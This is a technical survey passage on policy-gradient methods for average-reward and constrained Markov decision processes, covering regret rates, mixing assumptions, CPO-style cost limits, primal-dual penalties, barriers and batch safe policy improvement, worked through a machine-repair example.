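With exact action values, the rate improves from 1/√K to 1/K. The update moves probability towards actions with higher values, so the new policy's expected advantage, g_k(s), is nonnegative in every state. Howard's theorem then implies, independently of the regret bound, that no exact update lowers the average reward, whatever the step size.

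Arda and Eryilmaz also use these gains to bound the distance from the best policy. Averaging the logarithm of the update over the actions of π_{k+1} shows that ln Z_k(s) is at most β Σ_a π_{k+1}(a | s) Q̄_k(s, a). Using this in place of Hoeffding's lemma bounds the regret of round k in state s by

[ D_k(s) − D_{k+1}(s) ]/β + g_k(s).

Now average over d*. Let χ be the largest ratio d*(s)/d_{k+1}(s) over all states and updates. The average of g_k over d* is at most χ times its average over d_{k+1}, which by the identity is the gain from the update. With D_k for the average of D_k(s) over d*,

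ρ(π*) − ρ(π_k) ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/β + χ[ ρ(π_{k+1}) − ρ(π_k) ].

Both differences telescope, so the total shortfall is at most (ln n)/β + χ[ ρ(π*) − ρ(π_1) ] for any number of updates. The average shortfall therefore shrinks like 1/K, and so does the latest policy's shortfall, because no update makes the policy worse. In the machine example, this argument gives a bound of 1.45, and the actual total is 1.31. Arda and Eryilmaz credit the 1/K rate for natural policy gradient to a 2023 paper by Murthy and Srikant.

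Growing step sizes do better still. If β rises by a factor of at least χ/(χ−1) at every update, the same inequality gives

ρ(π*) − ρ(π_k) ≤ C (1 − 1/χ)^k,

where C depends on the starting policy. The learner need not know χ, because doubling β each time is enough to get this rate, or a rate of 1/2 per update if χ is below 2. Arda and Eryilmaz show that the rate cannot be improved in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In their four test problems, however, the typical ratio fell to between a tenth and a thousandth of its worst-case limit within 20 to 40 updates.

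The faster rates again depend on the difference in the states that the policies visit, through χ, a density ratio like the one in Kakade and Langford's work. In a discounted problem, a uniform restart distribution keeps this ratio finite. This does not work here because long-run frequencies do not depend on the start. Arda and Eryilmaz instead assume that the MDP is ergodic, which gives every state a positive long-run frequency under every policy.

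### Mixing and the size of the action values

Mixing affects even the basic regret bound, through M. Two actions in the same state can have very different values if the choice between them affects the state distribution for a long time. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, assume that one step of any policy multiplies the L1 distance between any two state distributions by at most e^(−1/σ), for some number σ ≥ 1. They call σ the mixing time, though it differs from t_mix above.

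With rewards between 0 and 1, two actions differ by at most 1 in immediate reward. Their later rewards differ by at most 1 + e^(−1/σ) + e^(−2/σ) + …, which is at most 1 + σ. So M ≤ 2 + σ ≤ 3σ.

This limit can be very loose. For the ordinary machine, whose rewards go up to 2, σ is 1.09 and the limit on M is 6.5, about ten times the true value. For the slow machine, σ is 166 and the limit is 997, although M is still 2/3. A workshop that knew only σ would choose steps about 1,500 times too small. Like the action-based bounds on long-run frequencies, the limit does not account for how little the next state changes when the machine is run hard.

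### Changing the policy before the chain settles

The derivation so far uses the long-run average reward of each policy. A learner that changes its policy at every step never receives exactly that average, because the state distribution does not have time to adjust fully to each new policy.

Even-Dar and colleagues had to deal with this lag because their rewards can change at every step. Their conference paper, *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), gives the example of a long road trip with fixed roads but changing traffic. The driver knows the roads and hears past traffic conditions on the radio. Running one learning algorithm per state keeps the computation manageable, because treating every policy as a separate option would require tracking n^|S| options, where |S| is the number of states.

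The method works because the policy changes slowly. At step t, the action probabilities in any state move by at most √(ln n / t) in L1 distance. The policy of j steps ago therefore differs from the present one by about j times that amount, but its influence on the state has shrunk by a factor of e^(−j/σ). The sum of j e^(−j/σ) over all j is about σ², so the lag in the state distribution is at most

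2σ²√(ln n / t) + 2e^(−t/σ).

Over T steps, the learner's average reward then falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

(4σ² + 3σ) √(ln n / T) + 4σ/T.

(This combines the two published versions. The conference paper has 8σ² because it also charges the fixed policy for changing. The journal paper corrects this but puts the 3σ under the square root, which cannot be right in general, since multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the regret by the same constant.)

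The bound does not depend on the number of states, but it can take a long time to become useful. With σ = 10 and two actions, it falls below 0.1 only after about 13 million steps.

The transitions must stay fixed, because otherwise d* would change from step to step and we could not exchange the sums. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that when the transitions can change, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best fixed policy's average reward unless P = NP. Their method also requires observing the rewards of actions that were not taken. *Online Markov decision processes under bandit feedback* removes that requirement, again assuming that every policy mixes quickly, and proves a total regret bound of order T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3).

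There is no lag when the process consists of episodes that restart from the same state. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, use the same decomposition for episodes of fixed length, with no mixing condition. Their algorithm's regret over T episodes grows like √T in the worst case, and only like a power of ln T when the losses are random draws from a fixed distribution. They also show that having to learn the transitions can cause regret even if the losses never change.

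### Estimating the action values

When the transitions are unknown, the learner has to use estimates Q̂_k. This adds to the shortfall of π_k the term

Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [ π*(a | s) − π_k(a | s) ] [ Q̄_k(s, a) − Q̂_k(s, a) ],

which is at most 2ε if every estimate is within ε of the truth. The errors that matter are those in states the best policy visits, and π_k may rarely go there. The learner also collects less and less data on the actions it is giving up. In the machine example, the hundredth policy runs the machine gently about once in 50 million working steps.

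Hao and colleagues keep each policy for a phase of ℓ steps and estimate its action values before updating. Longer phases give better estimates but leave time for fewer updates. The estimation error contributes about T/√ℓ to the total shortfall over T steps. With ordinary exponential weights, the online-learning regret contributes about √(Tℓ). The two terms are equal when ℓ = √T, which gives a total of order T^(3/4), the same rate as the earlier algorithm POLITEX.

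Hao and colleagues lower the total to T^(2/3) by using the last estimate as a forecast of the next one. The forecast is good when the policy changes little, because its action values then change little too. Each state's step size adapts to past forecast errors. With exact values, the regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of updates, so the online-learning part is roughly ℓ and the balance moves to ℓ = T^(2/3). An error that the function approximator cannot remove adds a term proportional to T. In experiments, the method usually learned faster than POLITEX, though the adaptive step size helped less in balancing a pole on a cart.

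The first-order methods of Li and colleagues make many small updates, so random errors in the estimates average out and only systematic errors need tight control. The average shortfall falls like 1/√K. With a simulator that can sample any state and action, reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of t_mix³|S|n/ε² samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. For learning from a single run, Li and colleagues add an estimator that explores when the policy itself is not random enough.

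Arda and Eryilmaz make few, large updates, so each set of estimates has to be accurate, which is harder to achieve without discounting. One can estimate a state's bias by running the policy from that state for m steps and summing r − ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the estimated average reward. A longer run captures more of the state's effect on later rewards but multiplies any error in ρ̂ by m. If ρ̂ is the mean of the same m rewards, the sum is always zero and gives no information. They therefore compute ρ̂ from the later part of each run, after the chain has had time to mix.

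They run these long simulations once per state and use one-step samples to compare actions. This reduces the factor t_mix³|S|n to t_mix³|S| + t_mix²|S|n. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 100, the new factor is about one ninth as large. They also prove that no method that estimates all action values to the same accuracy can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The total number of samples still contains χ³.

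Larger steps do not amplify the estimation errors. If every estimated action value is within ε of its true value, the final shortfall is at most 2(χ+1)ε plus a term that shrinks geometrically. For the machine, χ is at most 2.25, so errors of up to 0.01 add at most 0.065 to this bound.

### Queues with countably many states

In a queueing network with no limit on queue length, M is infinite. The cost at each step is the number of waiting jobs, and clearing a queue of q jobs takes time proportional to q, so the queue's effect on total cost grows like q². If a queue shrinks by 0.2 jobs per step on average, a queue of 10 jobs adds about 250 to the total cost and a queue of 100 adds about 25,000. No positive step size is therefore small enough for every state.

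Murthy and colleagues give each state its own step size, inversely proportional to a bound M(s) on the differences between action values there. The decomposition allows this because each state is a separate learning problem. The total shortfall is then at most

√(K ln n / 2) × Σ_s d*(s) M(s),

plus an estimation term proportional to K. M(s) grows with the square of the queue length, so the sum is finite if the best policy keeps the mean squared queue length finite. The estimates may also be less accurate for long queues, which are rare under that policy.

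The theorem replaces a common mixing time with three conditions that must hold for all policies with the same constants. Long queues tend to shrink, each step changes the queue lengths by a limited amount, and the chain can move between any two states in a certain finite set with at least a given probability in a given number of steps. Dai and Gluzman's theorem for queues requires only that the old policy be stable, but it covers one small update, not the distance from the best policy.

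Not every policy keeps queues short, so Murthy and colleagues change the system. When the queues are long, they use MaxWeight, a rule known to keep such networks stable, for most decisions. They use the learned policy with a probability inversely proportional to the queue length. This change may rule out the best policy for the original network. In experiments on cloud-computing problems with finitely many states, the state-dependent step sizes led to much faster convergence than a fixed step size.

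### What each result assumes about mixing

| Result | Rate for the shortfall | Condition on mixing | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues | σ²/√T, average | Every policy contracts distances at each step | A limit on action values, such as 3σ |
| Hao and colleagues | T^(−1/3), average | The same | Mixing time, to set the phase length |
| Li and colleagues | 1/√K, average | One mixing time covers every policy | A limit on the mixing time, to choose run lengths |
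| Murthy and colleagues | 1/√K, average | Replaced by conditions on queue lengths | The constants in those conditions |
| Arda and Eryilmaz | Geometric, final | Follows from ergodicity | Nothing for exact updates; a limit on the mixing time for estimates |

The rates leave out estimation errors that do not vanish. Being unichain or ergodic does not guarantee that an MDP satisfies Even-Dar and colleagues' contraction condition, although they say that the first is enough and Hao and colleagues say that the second is. Suppose a broken machine always spends one step in a second stage of repair before it works again. After one step, a machine that started working is either working or broken, while one that started broken is in the second stage. The two distributions do not overlap, so their distance has not shrunk and no finite σ exists, even though the machine is ergodic.

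Arda and Eryilmaz prove that a weaker property does hold. If an MDP with finitely many states and actions is ergodic under every policy, the same number of steps is enough to bring the chain close to its stationary distribution under each of them. Uniform mixing therefore does not have to be assumed separately, but the number of steps can be very large.

Lee and Ryu do not assume ergodicity. According to Arda and Eryilmaz, their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, rather than 1/ε², to come within ε of the best policy in its restricted set.

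### Average shortfall and improvement at each update

The average shortfall can be small even if some updates make the policy worse. In the machine example, the bound of 0.025 over 100 policies would still hold if five of them were "always gentle", the worst policy available, and the rest were close to optimal.

This cannot happen with exact values, because then no update lowers the average reward, but it can happen with estimates. Suppose the workshop runs the machine hard half the time and has an unusual number of breakdowns during a short phase. It then estimates that running the machine hard is worse by 0.2, when it is actually better by 0.57. The next update at β = 0.353 lowers the share of hard running to 48 percent and the average reward from 1.071 to 1.064. Later updates can make up for the loss, which is all the average bound requires, so the bound is the wrong guarantee for a workshop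 that must not lose money in any week.

The published results also differ in which policy they cover. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds on average for a policy picked at random from the whole sequence. Arda and Eryilmaz's guarantee holds with high probability for the last policy, but not for each policy before it.

Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, change the policy's parameters slightly at random and keep the new policy only if its average cost is lower. The method needs no action values, and the cost never rises if the comparison is exact. But they prove only that the method approaches a policy where the gradient of the cost is close to zero, and such a policy can be far from the best one.

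## Keeping costs below a limit during learning

An update can raise the average reward and still be unacceptable because of something the reward leaves out, such as the time a machine spends broken. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) scores such things separately by adding one or more cost functions c(s, a) to an ordinary MDP, each with a limit b. The goal is the policy with the highest score among those whose expected costs stay within every limit. Costs can be scored in the same three ways as rewards, and J_c(π) and ρ_c(π) stand for the discounted and long-run average cost.

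Suppose each step in which the workshop's machine is broken has a cost of 1, and the long-run average cost may not exceed 0.2. The average cost is 0.167 for "always gentle" and 0.375 for "always hard". If the operator runs the working machine hard with probability θ, the average cost is (0.1 + 0.2θ)/(0.6 + 0.2θ), which reaches the limit at θ = 0.125. The average reward is then 0.9, compared with 0.833 for "always gentle". The best policy within the limit therefore has to randomise, which is never necessary without a limit.

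For a small MDP with known transitions, linear programming finds the best policy within the cost limit. It solves for the share of time spent on each state and action, and both the average reward and the average cost are linear in these shares. In the machine example, each extra 0.01 of time spent broken comes with 0.02 of extra reward. Ordinary planning, which works backwards from the last step, fails here. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) points out that constrained MDPs do not satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality. Whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on how much of the limit the policy uses up in the others.

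### Certifying the cost of an untried policy

The performance-difference identity holds for a cost as well as for a reward, with the old policy's cost advantage A_{c,π} in place of A_π. The bounds on the surrogate's error carry over too, and for a cost the upper side is the useful one. Let m_c be the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. In the average-cost case, Theorem 1 of Zhang and Ross becomes

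ρ_c(π') ≤ ρ_c(π) + E[ Ā_{c,π}(s, a) ] + 2(κ* − 1) m_c × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ],

where the first average takes states from the old policy. If the right-hand side is at most b, the new policy is within the limit, and nobody has to run it to find out.

In the machine example, a breakdown adds 5/3 to the total cost, so one hard step has a cost advantage of 0.2 × 5/3 = 1/3. When learning starts from "always gentle", the surrogate estimate of the average cost is 0.167 + 0.278θ, and the mixing penalty adds 0.926θ². The table gives the largest θ that each estimate allows. The last row also uses the bound η = 0.2 on how much a change of action can alter the next-state distribution.

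| Estimate of the cost | Largest θ | True broken time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| Surrogate alone | 0.120 | 0.199 | 0.897 |
| Surrogate with mixing penalty | 0.092 | 0.191 | 0.883 |
| The same, with η | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.893 |

The certified step achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. After running the new policy and measuring its cost, the workshop can repeat the calculation. The second update raises θ to 0.122 and the third to 0.125, and no policy along the way exceeds the limit.

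The surrogate overstates the cost here, which is the safe direction, for the same reason that it overstates the gain in reward: the hard-run machine spends less time working. It understates the cost when the new policy spends more time in the states where its own choices are costly. Suppose the limit is instead on how often the mechanic uses a risky repair method, which works no faster than the usual one. The old policy runs the machine gently and never uses the method, while the new one runs it hard and uses the method whenever the machine is broken. The surrogate uses the old policy's share of broken time, so it predicts that the mechanic will use the method in 16.7 percent of steps, which is within a limit of 20 percent. The true figure is 37.5 percent. The mixing penalty is far above the limit, so the full bound rules out the change.

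### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues turned the discounted bounds into a learning method. In its ideal form, the method maximises the lower bound on the reward at each update while keeping the upper bound on the cost within the limit. If the first policy is within the limit, every later one is too, and the reward never falls. But as with TRPO's theorem, the steps would be very small when γ is close to 1.

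Their practical algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), drops both penalties and adds a trust region, as TRPO does:

maximise L_π(π') subject to

J_c(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_{c,π}(s, a) ] ≤ b and E_{s from d_π}[ D_KL(π', π)(s) ] ≤ δ.

With the penalty gone, the surrogate can be wrong about the cost. The constraint keeps the surrogate cost at or below b, so only the error term can push the true cost over it. Pinsker's inequality then gives the worst case:

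J_c(π') ≤ b + √(2δ) γ m_c/(1−γ)².

This guarantee is weak. Suppose an operator runs a machine hard one time in ten, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a limit of 0.2 on the discounted share of time the machine is broken. The exact CPO update raises the share of hard running to 13.7 percent. The true cost stays just under 0.2, but the formula guarantees only that it will not exceed 0.365.

For a neural network, CPO approximates the reward and cost surrogates by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. With g and q for the slopes of the reward and cost surrogates, and H for the matrix of the quadratic, the new parameters are

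x_new = x + (1/λ) H⁻¹ (g − νq).

The program recomputes the multipliers λ and ν at every update. If the limit does not restrict the step, ν is zero and the update is the same as TRPO's. Otherwise, ν directs the step away from policies with higher cost. The program then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold.

Errors in the estimates can still produce a policy so far over the limit that nothing in the trust region satisfies the constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

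x_new = x − √( 2δ / (qᵀH⁻¹q) ) H⁻¹q,

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

As a further margin of safety, the researchers constrained the sum of the cost and the probability, estimated by a learned model, that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The added probability also gives the learner a signal of danger before any real cost occurs.

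They tested CPO on simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. They compared CPO with primal-dual optimization, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts that multiple gradually during training. Each method had 5 runs with the point mass and 10 with the other robots. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it with the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, the cost rose sharply when the ant learned to run, because the penalty could not grow fast enough. In all but one task, these comparisons use the inflated cost, since that is what the algorithm constrains.

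Fixed penalties did worse. In the circle task, the ant robot behaved as if there were no limit when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

### Limits on the long-run average

Like the other discounted bounds, CPO's worst case diverges as γ approaches 1. A 2019 paper by Tessler and colleagues, as Zhang and Ross report it, took the approach to be unsuitable for limits on average cost. They reply that only the bound diverges. The surrogate's actual error has a finite limit, and Theorem 1 bounds it:

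ρ_c(π') ≤ b + (κ* − 1) m_c √(2δ).

For the machine that runs hard one time in ten, the average-cost update raises θ to 0.125, and this formula gives an upper bound of 0.202 on the fraction of time the machine is broken.

A limit on average cost can also be the only kind that controls what the workshop cares about, which is the share of time the machine is broken in the long run. On the slow machine at γ = 0.9, "always hard" has a discounted share of broken time of only 0.025, well below a limit of 0.2, but its long-run share is 0.375.

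Zhang and Ross modified CPO to use average-cost advantages and a second critic for the cost. They tested it with 10 random seeds on MuJoCo robots that had to keep their average speed below 2.0, and report that it learned high-performing policies while enforcing the limit.

They called this algorithm ACPO, for average-cost CPO. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) use the same abbreviation for their own method and present it as the first practical one for average-cost limits. The two updates are nearly the same. The newer method's recovery step mixes two directions, one that lowers the cost and one that lowers the reward. Lowering the reward helps only in tasks where high reward goes with high cost, which they say is true of their test tasks.

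The paper also replaces κ* − 1 with a smaller constant, the largest value of 1/√(1−λ) over all policies and all eigenvalues λ other than 1. The resulting bound on the shift in long-run frequencies is false in general. For the operator who looks after two machines and almost always stays put, the new constant is 22.4. The change of policy has an average size of 0.001, so the bound allows a shift of at most 0.022, but the long-run frequencies move by 0.25. The counterexample still works if walking over fails one time in a thousand, which makes every policy's chain ergodic, as the lemma requires. The paper's bound on cost violations uses the same constant, so it is unproven as it stands. With κ* − 1 restored, a policy that starts within the cost limit has Zhang and Ross's guarantee.

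The experiments do not depend on that constant. Agnihotri and colleagues trained ACPO five times on each task and compared it with CPO and other discounted methods at γ = 0.999. When the point mass gathered apples, ACPO's average reward was 52.5 percent higher than CPO's, without more violations, and with the ant it was 41.1 percent higher. ACPO exceeded the limit more often on two harder traffic-like tasks, Grid and Bottleneck, though the researchers still rank it first. They removed the randomness from each policy before measuring its cost, so the results do not show what costs the robots incurred while exploring.

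### Limits per episode

Many limits apply to a whole task, such as the maximum number of collisions in one delivery. The finite-horizon identity, used instead of the discounted one, expresses the change in total cost as a sum of cost advantages over the steps of the episode. Agnihotri and colleagues build e-COP on this identity, and avoid CPO's matrix calculations by using PPO's clipped surrogates for both reward and cost.

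A penalty that starts only at the limit makes the learner's behaviour change abruptly there. The e-COP method therefore adds a quadratic term. Write Ψ for the predicted cost minus the limit, λ for the current multiplier and β for a damping factor. The penalty is

(β/2) × ( max{0, Ψ + λ/β}² − λ²/β² ).

It takes effect once Ψ rises above −λ/β, so the learner slows down before it reaches the limit. After each episode, the program adds β times the measured excess to λ, without letting λ fall below zero. For large enough β and λ, the paper proves that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The proof concerns a version that uses the new policy's states, whereas the program uses the old policy's. The paper gives no bound on the violation at each update. (The printed cost term also has a minus sign that would reward higher costs, presumably a slip.)

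The researchers ran each method five times for 500 episodes of 200 steps. The table gives average returns, with costs in brackets, for the seven tasks with a single limit. FOCOPS is a first-order alternative to CPO, and PCPO projects each policy back towards the permitted set. P3O adds a fixed penalty to PPO, while PPO-L adds a learned penalty.

| Task (limit) | e-COP | Best other method within the limit | CPO |
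|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (20) | 1652.5 (17.3) | FOCOPS, 1734.1 (19.7) | 1465.1 (18.5) |
| PointCircle (10) | 110.5 (9.8) | P3O, 89.1 (9.9) | 65.3 (9.5) |
| AntCircle (10) | 198.6 (9.8) | P3O, 182.6 (9.8) | 127.1 (10.1) |
| PointReach (25) | 81.5 (24.5) | PCPO, 73.2 (24.9) | 89.2 (33.3) |
| AntReach (25) | 70.8 (24.2) | P3O, 73.6 (24.8) | 102.3 (35.1) |
| Grid (75) | 258.1 (71.3) | PPO-L, 276.3 (71.8) | 178.1 (69.3) |
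| Bottleneck (50) | 345.1 (49.7) | PPO-L, 298.3 (41.4) | 388.1 (54.3) |

CPO got the highest reward on both Reach tasks, but only by going far over the cost limit. The average cost of e-COP was within the limit on every task. The paper's claim that e-COP outperforms all the other methods is too strong, since another method got more reward within the limit on Humanoid, AntReach and Grid, although only the Humanoid difference is clearly larger than the noise. The costs are noisy too. On AntReach, the 95 percent interval for e-COP's cost is 24.2 ± 8.4, so five runs are not enough to establish that its expected cost is below 25.

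### Penalties that adjust over time

Primal-dual methods look after the limit in the long run instead of at each update. They train on the penalised reward r − νc and adjust the multiplier ν:

ν_new = max{ 0, ν + a( J_c(π) − b ) },

where a is a step size. While the cost is too high the penalty grows, and when there is room to spare it shrinks.

The machine example shows what can go wrong. A unit of extra broken time comes with 2 units of extra reward, so the best policy for the penalised reward is "always hard" if ν is below 2 and "always gentle" if it is above. Suppose the workshop starts at ν = 0 with a = 1, updates ν once a week, and each week uses the best policy for the current penalty. It runs the machine hard for 12 weeks before the penalty is large enough to make it switch. From then on, each hard week is followed by five or six gentle ones. Hard weeks make up 16 percent of the total,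 so the long-run average cost is exactly 0.2 and the average reward is 0.9, the best possible within the cost limit. But no single week uses the best policy within that limit, and in every hard week the machine is broken 37.5 percent of the time.

Theorists therefore distinguish two ways of adding up violations over T episodes. The weak violation sums J_c(π_t) − b, so cautious episodes cancel out costly ones. The strong violation counts only the excesses:

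Σ_t max{ 0, J_c(π_t) − b }.

In the workshop, ν is the running total of the weak violation, which never exceeds 2.2. The strong violation grows without limit and reaches about 30 after 1,000 weeks. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for crashes by being overly careful on other trips.

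Efroni and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner who does not know the transitions can keep the strong violation to order √T. Their algorithm solves a linear program over occupancies, which is slow for large problems. In 2024, Müller and colleagues published the first policy optimization method with a guarantee of this kind, with a rate of T^0.93. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this rate gives an average violation of 0.38 per episode, compared with 0.001 for √T.

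Stradi and colleagues achieve a √T bound with a policy optimization method whose multiplier takes only two values. It is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the cost within the limit, and otherwise (L + 1)/ρ_s, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ_s is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limits. The larger value is high enough that breaking a limit never gives a net gain. In the machine example, any penalty above 2 that applies only to the excess makes it optimal to stay exactly at the limit, so the learner has no reason to jump back and forth. Because the multiplier switches, the penalised reward changes unpredictably between episodes, so the method uses an algorithm that handles arbitrary rewards and improves the policy state by state.

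The user has to know ρ_s, and √T growth still permits violations. They become rare on average, but no particular episode is guaranteed to be safe.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) try to shorten the cost-limit violations of deep-learning methods. When the cost exceeds the limit by x, the shortest distance back to the limit is x divided by the steepness of the cost as a function of the network's parameters. CSPO adds a correction based on this distance to the ordinary multiplier. A violation therefore affects the policy immediately, and the effect is stronger where the cost changes more slowly. The correction is zero within the limit, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem. The paper proves that a small step reduces the excess cost if the excess is large enough, so small violations can still persist.

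### Barriers

A learner that must never exceed the limit can start from a policy known to be safe and approach the limit from inside. Log-barrier methods maximise

J(π) + w ln( b − J_c(π) ), with a small weight w.

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the remaining slack, b − J_c(π), shrinks to zero. In the machine example with average reward and cost, the best policy for this objective leaves a slack of w/2 and lowers the average reward by exactly w. With w = 0.01, the machine is broken 19.5 percent of the time and the average reward is 0.89 instead of 0.9.

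Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that such a method, with suitable step sizes, keeps every policy during learning within the limits with high probability. The method needs no simulator, and its final policy comes within ε of the best, apart from an error due to the limited class of policies. It takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, compared with ε⁻⁴ for the best comparable method, which guarantees only that violations average out to zero. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. The extra data is used to estimate costs and gradients accurately enough to stay within the limits.

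Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a term to TRPO's divergence. With a logarithmic barrier, where x and x' are the old and new slack, the term is a positive weight times

x/x' − 1 − ln(x/x').

This term is zero if the slack does not change and infinite if the new policy uses up all the slack, so every policy in the trust region is safe. With a weight of 1 on the term and a trust-region size of δ = 0.01, one update can use at most about 13 percent of the remaining slack. Unlike the log barrier, this method leaves the objective unchanged, so it does not have to give up reward.

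An exact version of the algorithm that starts from a safe policy would never violate the cost limit, but it would need the true cost of each candidate policy, which was the original difficulty. The practical algorithm uses the surrogate cost instead, and if a policy turns out to be unsafe, it updates the policy only to lower the cost. Milosevic and colleagues report competitive returns and fewer violations than other methods. They say CPO tends to oscillate around the limit because its estimates are noisy and its constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

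Belouadah and colleagues later compared 12 methods on nine tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. These are some of the average costs over the last 100 training epochs, after discarding the highest and lowest quarters. PPO-Lag is PPO with an ordinary primal-dual penalty.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 24.5 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
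| Humanoid, speed limit | 18.0 | 25.5 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 7.1 | 22.6 | 28.1 | 23.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 24.8 |
| PointButton | 24.4 | 24.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 |
| CarButton | 23.4 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 34.8 |

C-TRPO stayed well within the limit in the running tasks but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks, where costs come from entering unsafe areas. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it earned less reward than C-TRPO on HalfCheetah (2,008 versus 2,749). The researchers used different correction strengths for running and navigation. Final costs also leave out most of training, and the separate measure of how often each method broke the limit ignores the first 30 percent, which is the most dangerous period for a robot learning in the real world.

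### Rare disasters and unknown constants

A limit on expected cost allows rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has an expected cost of 10, and so does a policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Averages over time also don't distinguish many short failures from a few long ones. At θ = 0.125, the ordinary machine and the slow one are both broken 20 percent of the time, but a breakdown lasts 2 steps on average for the ordinary machine and 200 for the slow one.

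One reply is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 5 percent. It is 10 for the first policy above and 200 for the second. *Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*TRC*, 2023) uses this measure in a trust-region method based on CPO's update. Such a limit still allows disasters that are rare enough. If the cost of 1,000 occurs once in 10,000 episodes, it adds only 2 to the average of the worst 5 percent.

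Another option is to define the cost as 1 if a disaster occurs and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the probability of disaster. A limit of one in a thousand is then easy to state, but confirming it with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 episodes under the same policy, even if no disaster occurs in any of them. A learner changes its policy long before that.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes shields, which use a safety model to test each action the learner proposes before it reaches the environment. The model can be a formal specification, a model of the dynamics or a learned predictor. Unlike a limit on averages, a shield can stop a single catastrophic action, but only if its model classifies the action as dangerous.

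As with rewards, the experiments use a fixed δ and do not compute the constants m_c and κ*, so there is no guarantee that any particular update stays within the limit.

Even with known constants, the workshop would have to measure its present cost accurately. After the first certified update, the machine is broken 19.1 percent of the time, which leaves a slack of 0.009 below the limit of 0.2. An estimate from 1,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.019, roughly twice the slack. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 takes about 86,000 steps. A workshop with less data can aim for a lower limit, as CPO does in effect by inflating the cost, and accept a lower reward. In December 2025, the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, which includes both ACPO and e-COP, called the challenge of meeting safety constraints during learning "largely unresolved".

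## Improving on an existing policy from recorded data

The methods for keeping costs near a limit still run each new policy to measure it. In batch safe policy improvement, a program receives a fixed set of recorded steps, usually from the baseline policy π, and has to return a policy π' without trying it. The method is safe if, for a chosen error probability δ and margin ζ,

J(π') ≥ J(π) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ.

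The probability is over the random draw of the recorded data. If many workshops each logged the same kind of machine and used the method, at most a fraction δ of them should end up with a policy worse than the baseline by more than ζ. A method that always returns the baseline meets this condition, so the difficulty is to improve on the baseline as well.

### Ten trials of hard running

Suppose the workshop adds a few trials of hard running to its log, and already knows the rewards, the repair rate of 0.5 and the gentle breakdown rate of 0.1. The only unknown is p, the probability that a hard step causes a breakdown. Under the gentle policy a breakdown loses 5/3 in later reward, so the average-reward advantage of running hard is

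1 − (p − 0.1) × 5/3,

which is positive as long as p is below 0.7.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. After n trials, it gives 95 percent confidence that p is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / (2n)). If the machine breaks down in 3 of 10 trials, the limit is 0.3 + 0.387 = 0.687, and the workshop can certify the switch. If it breaks down in 1 of 5 trials, the limit is 0.747, which is too high to certify the switch. The exact binomial limits are tighter, at 0.607 and 0.657, and would certify the switch in both cases. The workshop has to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good raises the error rate.

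This argument does not depend on a mixing constant. By the performance-difference identity, the gain is the new policy's share of working time, times its share of hard running, times the advantage. The first two factors are positive, so the gain has the same sign as the advantage, however much the occupancy shifts. The ten trials are therefore enough to certify even a full switch to "always hard", whereas Zhang and Ross's theorem, with exact advantages, guarantees improvement only for shares of hard running below 0.30. The size of the gain still depends on the occupancy. The switch gains 0.417 per step at the true p of 0.3, but would gain only 0.009 if p were 0.687.

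The workshop's caution can also make it miss an improvement. At the true rate, about 35 percent of such experiments produce more than three breakdowns, and the workshop then keeps running the machine gently.

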